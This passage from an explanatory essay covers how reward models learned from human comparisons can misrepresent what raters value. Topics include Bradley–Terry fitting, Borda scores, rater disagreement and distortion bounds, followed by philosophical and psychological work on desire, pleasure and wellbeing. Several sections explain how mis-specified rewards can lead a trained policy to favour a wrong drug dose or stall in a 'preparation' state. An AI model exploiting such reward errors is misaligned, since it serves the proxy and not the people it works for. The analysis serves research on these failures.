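| Spelling slip | 2.94 | 5% | 0.3% | less than one in a trillion |
| Dosage error | 0.41 | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |

With β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' odds. A lower β weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference policy and nearly eliminates even the dosage error, as long as avoiding that error doesn't lower the reward in other ways.

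Suppose the policy must choose between an answer with the right dose and a spelling slip, and a perfectly spelled answer with the wrong dose. If the penalties add, the answer with the wrong dose scores 2.94 − 0.41 = 2.54 points higher (calculated before rounding). If both answers start out equally likely, the trained policy gives the wrong dose 93% of the time with β = 1 and 99.4% of the time with β = 0.5. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow when the policy is free to drift.

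Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It has the same problem, because it solves the same formula for r. The gap between two answers equals β times the difference in their values of ln(π / π_ref), and DPO puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. GRPO's normalisation divides by the group's standard deviation, so if a group contains only two kinds of answer, the advantages are the same whether the gap is 0.41 or 2.94. The dosage error then counts as much as the spelling slip, but no more, when they occur on separate prompts. When both occur in one group, the wrong dose with perfect spelling still gets a higher advantage than the right dose with a spelling slip.

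### Asking how much it matters

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the best language model from choices between answers alone. Two developers might agree on which answer is better for every prompt, while one cares mostly about medical questions and the other mostly about style. Their raters would produce identical data, so any algorithm would give both developers the same model. If the feasible models trade medical accuracy against style, that model is not the best one for at least one developer. Whitfill and Slocum observed such trade-offs in one DPO run, where 27% of the validation prompts they tracked had a higher loss than at the start, although the overall loss had fallen.

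Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and to fit the score gaps to these amounts. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In a first test, raters compared two versions of a model that differed on only three prompts, so they could say directly which version they preferred. Fitting to payments selected a preferred version in 90% of cases, against 83% for standard DPO. In the only 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

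In a full training run, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% against 51.1%. When the results were weighted by what raters said they would pay, the figures were 56.7% for the payment method and 52.8% for standard DPO. The payment method did worse on questions of style. This is consistent with it shifting effort towards differences that raters consider important. But the payments were hypothetical, and a rater who overlooks a dosage error won't offer anything to correct it.

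### Differences that raters overlook

An even split between two answers can mean that they are about equally good, or that the difference is large but hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". In his model, the log odds of a choice are

default + attention × considered difference.

The considered difference is what the rater would conclude after taking in everything relevant. The rater's attention varies between comparisons, and the default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format.

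The gap of 0.41 for the dosage error could therefore reflect a considered difference of 0.41 with an attention of 1, or one of 8.1 with an attention of 0.05. More votes would estimate the 60% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Even when attention is known and there is no default, halving a low attention roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better. Xing concludes that developers should help raters notice important differences, instead of only collecting more labels.

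Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose the considered values of three answers are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C have the same layout, so a rater quickly sees what C leaves out, while A has a different layout and is hard to compare with either. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, and B beats C in 88%. Every majority favours the better answer. But if all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. No scores can match all three rates. The best fit puts B well above C because B beats C so often, and it puts A below B because A beats C only narrowly.

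### Choices that no scores can fit

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds around any loop of answers must sum to zero. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in 75%, each difference in score is ln 3, so A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The rates in Xing's example break this rule even though the majorities are in a consistent order. A cycle of majorities, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, breaks it more obviously.

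*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that preference cycles can arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Suppose raters choose the shorter answer unless the longer one is much more accurate. A is the shortest, B is slightly longer and slightly more accurate, and C is longer and more accurate still. A beats B and B beats C because the winner is shorter, but C beats A because it is much more accurate. A Bradley–Terry fit will still give each answer a score, and the scores alone won't reveal the cycle.

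Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. He used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the squared variation in the log odds was cyclic, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. Noise would rarely produce a figure this high (p = 0.008), but the effect is small, because a single set of scores describes most of the pattern. The result also doesn't show that attention causes the cycles, since combining votes from many people on many prompts can create them too.

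### Goals mixed with beliefs

Even an attentive rater may choose something for what she expects it to lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that sees a person choose vegetables over ice cream. The choice alone doesn't show why she made it. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste but wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

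*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who compares short sequences of chess moves and cares only about winning. She will often pick the sequence in which the opponent loses a queen, because she believes this helps her win. A reward model fitted as if her choices depended only on the rewards within each sequence will score capturing queens as a goal in itself. Raters of chatbot answers might likewise favour answers with citations because they expect those answers to be accurate, and the reward model would then give higher scores to answers with citations, whether or not the answers were accurate.

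Researchers have proposed three accounts of what people compare when they judge part of a longer course of events:

| Account | What the person compares |
|---|---|
| Summed reward | Σr, the rewards within the sequence |
| Regret (lower is better) | V\*(start) − Σr − V\*(end), if nothing is left to chance |
| Bootstrapped return | Σr + V(end) |

V\* is the true value of a situation under the best policy, and V is whatever the person believes will follow, rightly or wrongly.

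*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the regret account with two short clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it escapes an almost certain crash with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −5 for the scrape and −50 for a crash. The first clip's rewards sum to 0 and the second's to −5, so by summed reward, the first clip is better. But in the first clip the car goes from a safe situation worth 0 to one worth −50, so the regret is 50. In the second, it starts in a situation worth −5, since a scrape is the best possible outcome, and ends in safety, so the regret is 0. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip. Knox and colleagues also collected people's choices in a grid world. Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards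 learned with the regret model led to policies that matched people's preferences better.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the two accounts agree when both sequences start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Complete answers to a single question meet these conditions if nothing follows the answer. The choice between the accounts therefore matters more for clips of robots, parts of conversations and agents halfway through a task.

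The regret account assumes that the rater knows how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a robot in a grid with treasure on the right. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right one may prefer a step to the left. If the robot assumes she knows the layout, it will infer that she wants something at the left edge. With the bootstrapped return, the robot learns her expectations V along with the reward r, so it can pursue her goal using its own knowledge of the grid. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers the right reward function for a broad class of preferences, provided the person's choices between sequences fit her preferences over whole futures.

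An agent can perform very badly if its reward function mistakes means for ends. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that moves from an ordinary state with a reward of 0, through a preparation state with a reward of −1, to a goal with a large reward, and then returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent takes 100 steps on average to leave the ordinary state. Each cycle then lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose a learned reward function gives preparation +5 because people choose it so often. Under that function, a cycle earns only 105 in 102 steps, while staying in preparation earns 5 at every step. The agent therefore stays in preparation forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

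Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard method can cause this failure. If people compare single steps from the same state and consider the future, fitting summed reward to their choices recovers each state's value, up to a constant, instead of its reward. Their proof of harm covers only this small environment. They expect similar problems wherever the agent can rarely return to the real goal but can stay in a promising situation indefinitely.

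The same fitting error can be much less harmful if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines this case, in which the learned "reward" is each action's advantage relative to the best action. If learned exactly, this advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other, as in the shaped maze, so maximising it leads to the right policy. The agent gains nothing by staying in a promising situation, whereas an agent trained with value as its reward gains at every step it stays there.

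### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to get the gaps between scores right. If a system only has to pick the best of several answers, any scores that put them in the right order will do. One common method is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, confirm that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for this method.

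Policy-gradient training depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. If the likely answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, their advantages are tiny, and without rescaling the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues prove that training becomes extremely slow when a reward model barely separates the answers a policy is likely to give. To test this, they used a strong reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and compared several ways of training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but kept the scores close together. It improved the answers more slowly than reward models that ranked at most 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly, even though all of them had the same overall scale. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate models worked better than training on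 the stand-in itself. With longer training, though, the gains from inaccurate reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

The spacing of the scores also matters because a policy is a gamble over answers, and scores that order the answers correctly can still rank gambles wrongly, as Knox's example of the risky drive showed. Suppose one chatbot always gives Ana a decent answer, while another gives an excellent answer 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. The second chatbot has the higher average if the dangerous, decent and excellent answers score 0, 1 and 2, but the lower one if they score −20, 1 and 2. Best-of-N sampling would pick the same answer with either set of scores. If the decent and excellent answers still score 1 and 2, but raters prefer the decent answer to the dangerous one only 60% of the time, the dangerous answer scores just 0.41 less than the decent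 one, and the second chatbot has the higher average.

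## What the score becomes when raters disagree

The Bradley–Terry model treats all raters as one person whose choices are noisy, so a 60–40 split counts as a small difference in quality. But the split could also mean that 60% of raters always prefer one answer and 40% always prefer the other. The reward model gives each answer a single score in both cases.

Suppose a chatbot can suggest peanut noodles (A), tomato pasta (B) or plain rice (C) for dinner. 60% of raters rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Raters always pick the dish they rank higher, and they compare every pair equally often.

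| Dish | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Fitted score (rice = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, noodles | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B, pasta | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C, rice | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

Pasta gets the top score, although most raters prefer noodles to pasta and most prefer noodles to rice. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same pattern, with five people and three colours, to argue in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that training from human feedback can override the majority.

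### Why the scores follow Borda

Dividing each dish's total by its number of opponents gives its average share of wins, called the Borda score after the eighteenth-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. The three scores are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The fitted scores always rank answers in the same order as their Borda scores if raters compare all pairs equally often, the number of votes is unlimited, and each answer can have any fitted score.

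The proof is short. At the minimum of the training loss, changing any one score slightly must gain nothing. For each answer y, this requires

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y beats z),

summed over all answers z, with y counted as tying with itself. The right side is y's Borda total plus ½ for the tie. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher total always goes with a higher score.

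For the three dishes, the fitted scores predict that noodles beat pasta 42% of the time and rice 78% of the time, and that pasta beats rice 82% of the time. The true figures are 60%, 60% and 100%. All three predictions are wrong, but each dish's predicted win rates add up to the correct total. For noodles, the predicted rates (0.42 + 0.78) and the true rates (0.60 + 0.60) both add up to 1.2.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, and so did Lester Ford in 1957. Zermelo, Bradley, Terry and Ford all assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for training from human feedback in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). There, the raters'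 identities are one example of "hidden context", which is something that affects the raters' choices but that the reward model never sees.

A real reward model is one network that scores every answer, so its scores can't be set independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a restricted model can rank two answers in the opposite order from the one all raters agree on. The theorem therefore describes the method's target, and actual scores can be worse.

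### The same votes, different stakes

Pasta is everybody's first or second choice, so a developer might accept it as a compromise. Whether it is the best choice for the raters' wellbeing depends on how much each dish matters to them. Assume that their gains share one scale, as any sum over persons requires:

| Who has more at stake | Gains of the 60% from A, B, C | Gains of the 40% from A, B, C | Average gain from A, B, C | Best dish |
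|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60%, who love peanuts | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 6, 1, 0.2 | Noodles |
| The 40%, who are allergic to them | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 0.6, 4.54, 2 | Pasta |

Every rater ranks the dishes the same way in both cases, so the comparisons are identical, however many the developer collects. No method that uses only the comparisons can pick the dish with the highest total in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general for learning from comparisons with hidden context.

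When the peanut lovers have more at stake, noodles have the highest average, followed by pasta and then rice, and the majority is right about every pair. The Borda score still puts pasta first. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that such cases exist, so checking that majorities favour the better answers isn't enough.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts students who need the money. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, but they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

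Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% claim to prefer rice to pasta, the totals become 1.2 for noodles, 0.8 for pasta and 1.0 for rice, so the 60% get their first choice, noodles.

### How large the loss can be

Researchers measure the loss by the method's distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. They take the worst case over all possible populations. Utility here is a number between 0 and 1 on a scale that all users share, so it does more than represent each person's choices.

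When raters always choose the same way between two options, the distortion of the Borda rule has no upper limit. If pasta were worth 0.01 to everyone instead of 1, and rice 0.005 to the 40%, pasta would still win even though the peanut lovers' noodles would be worth 600 times as much on average.

Noise helps, because a rater who hardly cares will sometimes pick either answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where u is that user's own utility and a higher β means less noise. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty for drift.) If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

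(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

when there are many possible answers.

The proof uses a population like this one, with β set to 5. About 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The few users with strong preferences nearly always vote for the special answer, and the many with weak preferences vote against it slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50–50 and nothing in the data identifies the special answer, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

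*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) improves the guarantee for the Borda rule at high β. At β = 10, it lowers the upper bound from 25 to 10.

| β | Chance of picking the better answer when utilities differ by 1 | Distortion no method can rule out | Borda's distortion is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

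These are worst cases, and an ordinary population may lose much less. But the figures for Borda also depend on the trained policy being able to put all its probability on the top answer. When a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy, Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In their example, nearly all comparisons involve an answer that the reference policy almost never writes, so the model is fitted mainly to that answer and fits poorly for the two answers the policy can choose between.

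### The score depends on the competition

Noodles lose to pasta only because of the rice. If raters had never seen rice, noodles would have won with 60% of the votes.

The scores also depend on how often raters compare each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when no scores fit all the win rates, training finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. For the three dishes, even if no rater changes her mind, noodles overtake pasta once raters compare those two more than twice as often as they compare either with rice.

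Near-duplicate answers have a similar effect. If the chatbot produces four slightly different recipes for peanut noodles, and we count them as equally good, each wins 54% of its comparisons on average, while pasta wins 52%. Language models often write the same answer in several ways, so this could easily happen by accident.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) tested how near-duplicates affect reward, using descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that mentioned romance got the highest average reward at first, but those that mentioned art got the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates.

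Their remedy weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-duplicates then split a weight, and in the Paris test the rewards stayed roughly the same. The developer has to decide what counts as close, though, and two answers with nearly the same wording can give different drug doses. The test also doesn't show how often duplicates cause problems when the raters are human.

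### Following majorities

Some developers replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Copeland puts noodles first. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound on distortion for Copeland as for Borda, so using majorities does not improve the guarantee.

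A maximal lottery assigns each answer a probability, chosen so that no other assignment would beat it on average when raters compare a random answer from each. If a majority of raters prefers one answer to each of the others, the lottery always picks that answer. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, each of the three answers gets a probability of one third.

Developers can approximate a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, without assigning scores to answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. The result holds even when there is a limit on how far the policy can drift, and regardless of which pairs the raters compare.

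The guarantee still depends on raters being noisy. If the allergic 40% never waver, they get noodles every night under the lottery, and the average gain is 0.6 when 4.54 was possible. When majorities form a cycle, users who ask the same question get different answers by chance. Exact duplicates make no difference, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can change the lottery.

### Looking for the groups

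The conflict over dinner largely disappears if the chatbot can serve noodles to the 60% and pasta to the 40%. The average gain is then 6.4 if the peanut lovers have more at stake and 4.6 if the allergic users do. Both figures are higher than any single dish would give, and the developer doesn't need to know which case is real.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that extends the best possible distortion guarantee for a whole population to every group at once, even if groups overlap. It still needs only one comparison per user. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The developer must name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them during both training and use. If membership reveals nothing about people's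 preferences, the guarantee is no better than before. Giving groups separate answers also doesn't help when one person's answer affects others, as with instructions for making a weapon.

When the groups are unknown, asking each person more than once can help. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies repeated votes by the same person on the same pair. If someone picks A in 7 of 10 votes, her utility gap is roughly ln(7/3)/β. A developer can average these gaps over people instead of pooling the votes. Simple averaging is biased, and it can need four times as many repeats each time the difference to be detected halves. Aiyer and Shao's better methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats.

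Such data are rare. In an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. The method also assumes that repeated votes are independent, although people may remember their earlier answers. It gives no information about stakes when raters never change their answers. Because it uses the same β for everyone, it assigns equal stakes to any two people who are equally consistent.

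Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model to give each reply a range of possible scores, which is wide where hidden context matters. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Using the bottom of each range as the score reduced this to 13%, but it also reduced accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%. Scoring replies this way is suitable when some are dangerous, but it can let a few raters with minor objections block a reply that helps everyone else a lot.

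### Choosing the weights openly

A developer who wants the highest total wellbeing has to measure how much each person gains and decide how to compare gains between people. The payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected measure strength of preference directly, assuming a dollar is worth the same to a rater however much she has already offered. They wanted to recover a single developer's preferences rather than add up wellbeing across raters, but their method still has to put several raters on one scale. To do this, they suggest dividing each rater's payments by the standard deviation of that rater's payments.

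If the aim is total wellbeing, that division is a welfare weight. It gives someone who hardly cares about any of the dishes as much influence as someone with an allergy. In the dinner example, noodles would still rank first when the peanut lovers have more at stake, but their lead over pasta would shrink to about 1.33 to 1.11, from 6 to 1. Without the division, a rater who can afford to offer more counts for more. A developer could correct for income or give extra weight to people who are badly off, but would then have to choose how much, and couldn't work that out from the raters' votes.

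## Where choice and wellbeing come apart in people

A developer could know exactly how strongly each person wants each dish and still not know which dish would benefit them, because people can want things that aren't good for them. The simplest reason is that they can be mistaken about how a dish will affect them. If Ben has a peanut allergy he doesn't know about, he may rank the peanut noodles first and offer to pay extra for them, even though they will make him ill.

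Addicts can know all the relevant facts and still want something that harms them, as when a smoker believes the warnings on the packet and lights up anyway. Other desires are poor guides to wellbeing because they have adapted to bad conditions. Amartya Sen pointed out that people who have long been deprived often want only what seems possible. A woman whose family never let her go to school may hope for nothing more than a quiet household. If she gets one, her desires are satisfied, but her life may still be going badly.

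People also want things that have little to do with their own lives. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious disease and strongly wanting her to recover. She recovers much later, after he has forgotten her. He got what he wanted, but it is hard to see how her recovery makes his life go better.

### Counting only some desires

In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood defends a theory that bases wellbeing on people's actual desires. On this theory, the noodles are good for Ben in one respect, because he wanted them, but bad for him overall, because they frustrate many of his other desires, such as the desire to breathe comfortably. This explanation works for most mistakes, but less well for the woman who never went to school, because she may have no frustrated desires to count against her situation.

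In informed-desire theories, a person's wellbeing depends only on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Harsanyi, whose theorem is about adding up individual utilities, held a view of this kind. He thought that what is good for a person is determined by her own preferences, as they would be if she had full information, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind.

Information would change Ben's order, but many smokers are already informed. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* describes two other ways to filter desires. One gives priority to desires about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish to stop craving cigarettes. The other, from Parfit, counts only "global" desires, which concern a whole life or a large part of it. On this view, a smoker who doesn't want to live as an addict is worse off for being one. But global desires can adapt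 to bad conditions too, and none of these filters clearly excludes the wish for the stranger's recovery. A theorist could exclude all desires about other people's lives, but a mother's hopes for her grown-up son seem to matter to how her own life goes.

Full information would also change the person who has it. A fully informed Ana would know how every series ends, so she might not want to watch any of them. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested asking what the informed person would want for her uninformed self. The informed Ana would then have to compare all the lives open to her, but some lives feel the way they do only to people who have known no other. And if she answers by working out what would be good for the uninformed Ana, the theory relies on the idea of wellbeing it was supposed to explain.

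### Choosing the more painful experience

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels, which is close to Bentham's meaning. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them. The toasters have the same decision utility but very different experienced utility.

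One way to score a whole episode starts with how good or bad each moment feels. It assumes that adding a neutral period changes nothing and that improving one part never makes the whole worse. On a suitable scale, the episode's total utility is then the sum of the utilities of its moments, and each minute counts equally, whenever it comes. Adding pain can therefore never improve an episode.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people's choices follow this rule. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Throughout both trials, they used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The researchers varied the order of the trials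 and then let each student choose which one to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long trial.

The choice depended on how the long trial ended:

| Discomfort in the last 30 seconds | Students | Chose the long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by 2 points or more | 21 | 17 |
| Fell by less, or not at all | 11 | 5 |

The researchers' explanation is that people judge a past episode roughly by the average of its worst and final moments, and largely ignore how long it lasted. For the 21 students in the first row, discomfort in the long trial averaged 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 at the end. If 8.5 was also the worst moment, this rule gives the short trial a score of 8.5 and the long one 6.45, even though the long trial contained the same minute of pain plus another 30 seconds.

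Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They reject the possible explanation that the students accepted a little more suffering for a better memory, because nobody mentioned this advantage. In other experiments, people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always chose the short one. In a second cold-water group, which did not use the dial, 24 of 37 also chose the long trial. All of these episodes were brief, so the results may not show how people judge longer experiences, such as a bad year.

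The experiment also raises a problem for informed-desire theories. People who have felt both trials usually choose the long one, while people who have only read about them choose the short one, and it isn't obvious which group is better informed. Doctors face a practical version of this question. In a study of 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but those patients remembered the whole procedure as less bad. *More pain or less?* (Broome, 1996) asks whether doctors should prolong pain in this way. The extra minute was probably worth it if the better memory brings a patient back for a test that finds a cancer, but it is much harder to justify if she never needs another test.

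Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say their analysis applies only where a separate value judgement has made experienced utility a relevant standard, and they don't claim that experience is all that matters.

### Wanting without liking

Changes in dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, can also separate choice from pleasure. In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of food and drugs. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed their minds. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in key brain areas never ate, drank or pursued any other reward voluntarily. Yet they showed the usual signs of liking when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating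 the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, but they showed no more liking for it.

According to Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), liking depends on a network of small, fragile "hedonic hotspots", while wanting depends on a larger, more robust dopamine system. Berridge suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

A rat's face is indirect evidence of what it feels, but studies of people support the same conclusion. Parkinson's patients, whose brains are short of dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such rewards. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They reported that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

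Robinson and Berridge put this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks because it is a pull towards something, often triggered by a cue, and can occur without conscious desire. They argue that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to drug cues for months or years, without making the drug more pleasant. Other researchers think addicts mainly want to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people also relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

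A desire theorist can reasonably reply that such a pull is not the kind of desire that matters for wellbeing. If so, people's choices are weaker evidence of what is good for them, because the pull also affects what they choose.

### Happiness does not follow total winnings

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, studied how rewards affect people's feelings from minute to minute. They gave 26 people £20 each and had them make 150 choices between a safe amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. Participants rated their happiness after every two or three choices. On average, they finished with £28.51, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

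The researchers found that this formula explained the ratings well:

Happiness = w₀ + Σ γᵏ (w₁Cₖ + w₂Eₖ + w₃Pₖ)

Here k is the number of choices back from the present. C is the safe amount, if the person took it. If she gambled, E is the gamble's average payout and P is the prediction error, the actual result minus that average. The w's are weights estimated for each person. This γ is a forgetting factor rather than a discount factor, and it shrinks the effect of past events. Its average was 0.61, so a pound won five choices ago had about 8% of the effect of a pound just won.

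All three weights were positive on average, with prediction errors counting for more than expectations. Suppose, for illustration, that the weight on expectations (w₂) is 4 and the weight on prediction errors (w₃) is 6. Two gambles that both end in £0 can then change happiness in opposite directions. Someone who takes an even chance of winning £2 or nothing, and wins nothing, has an expectation of £1 and a prediction error of −£1, so her happiness changes by 4 − 6 = −2. Someone who takes an even chance of losing £2 or nothing, and loses nothing, has an expectation of −£1 and a prediction error of +£1, so her happiness changes by −4 + 6 = +2.

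Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. A preregistered replication in 2021 mostly confirmed the original results, according to FORRT's replication atlas entry, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. In a further experiment, 22 people could see their total winnings at all times, and those who earned more tended to gain more happiness. The last ten choices seemed to account for this link, but with so few people the study could have missed a modest effect of total winnings.

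A follow-up study, *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), separated the effect of winning from that of prize size. In it, 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The prizes, in points, were displayed and changed at random, but participants had to learn from experience how likely each car was to win. They considered both the prizes and the chances of winning when they chose, but the size of the prize had little influence on how they felt afterwards. Their happiness depended mainly on whether their car won and how surprising that was.

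These results count against treating reward and pleasure as the same thing in humans. Money won predicts momentary happiness poorly, since the same amount can please or disappoint. The prediction error, which Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, considers as a measure of an artificial agent's welfare, predicts it better. But safe rewards and hopeful expectations also made people happier. Dopamine neurons appear to signal prediction errors, but dopamine may not cause the happiness. Rutledge and colleagues did not find significant evidence that activity in the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, explained how events affected happiness. They also cite a study in which a drug that boosts dopamine did not improve people's mood.

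Momentary happiness is also only part of how well a life goes. Even a hedonist would have to add it up over time. The prizes in these games were small, and someone who loses her rent money will probably feel the effects for much longer than ten choices.

### What brain data cannot settle

Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that brain data can only partly help us find out what is good for someone whose choices may be mistaken. In his model, the reward that drives a person's learning is separate from the welfare criterion U, which someone else uses to judge whether she is better off.

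In one version of the model, a person has a long-run utility u_L and a short-run utility u_S, and learns from a mixture of the two:

r = λu_L + (1 − λ)u_S

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is how much Ana's long-run concerns influence her choice, and it can drop when she meets a tempting cue. Suppose sleep is worth 0 to her in both the long run and the short run, while another episode is worth −2 in the long run and +5 in the short run. At lunchtime λ is 0.9, so the episode is worth 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 5 = −1.3 and she would choose sleep. At midnight the opening music starts and λ falls to 0.5, so the episode is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 5 = +1.5 and she watches it. If she had expected 0, the prediction error is positive and strengthens the habit.

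None of this determines whether the episode was good for her. The episode scores −2 if U is her long-run utility and +5 if U is her short-run utility. If a brain scan showed that λ fell at midnight, one observer could call that a lapse, while another could say that Ana is too strict with herself at lunchtime. Zhu proves that no amount of data on her choices and brain activity can show which criterion is right. In his model, U does not affect her choices or her brain activity, so the data are equally likely under either criterion.

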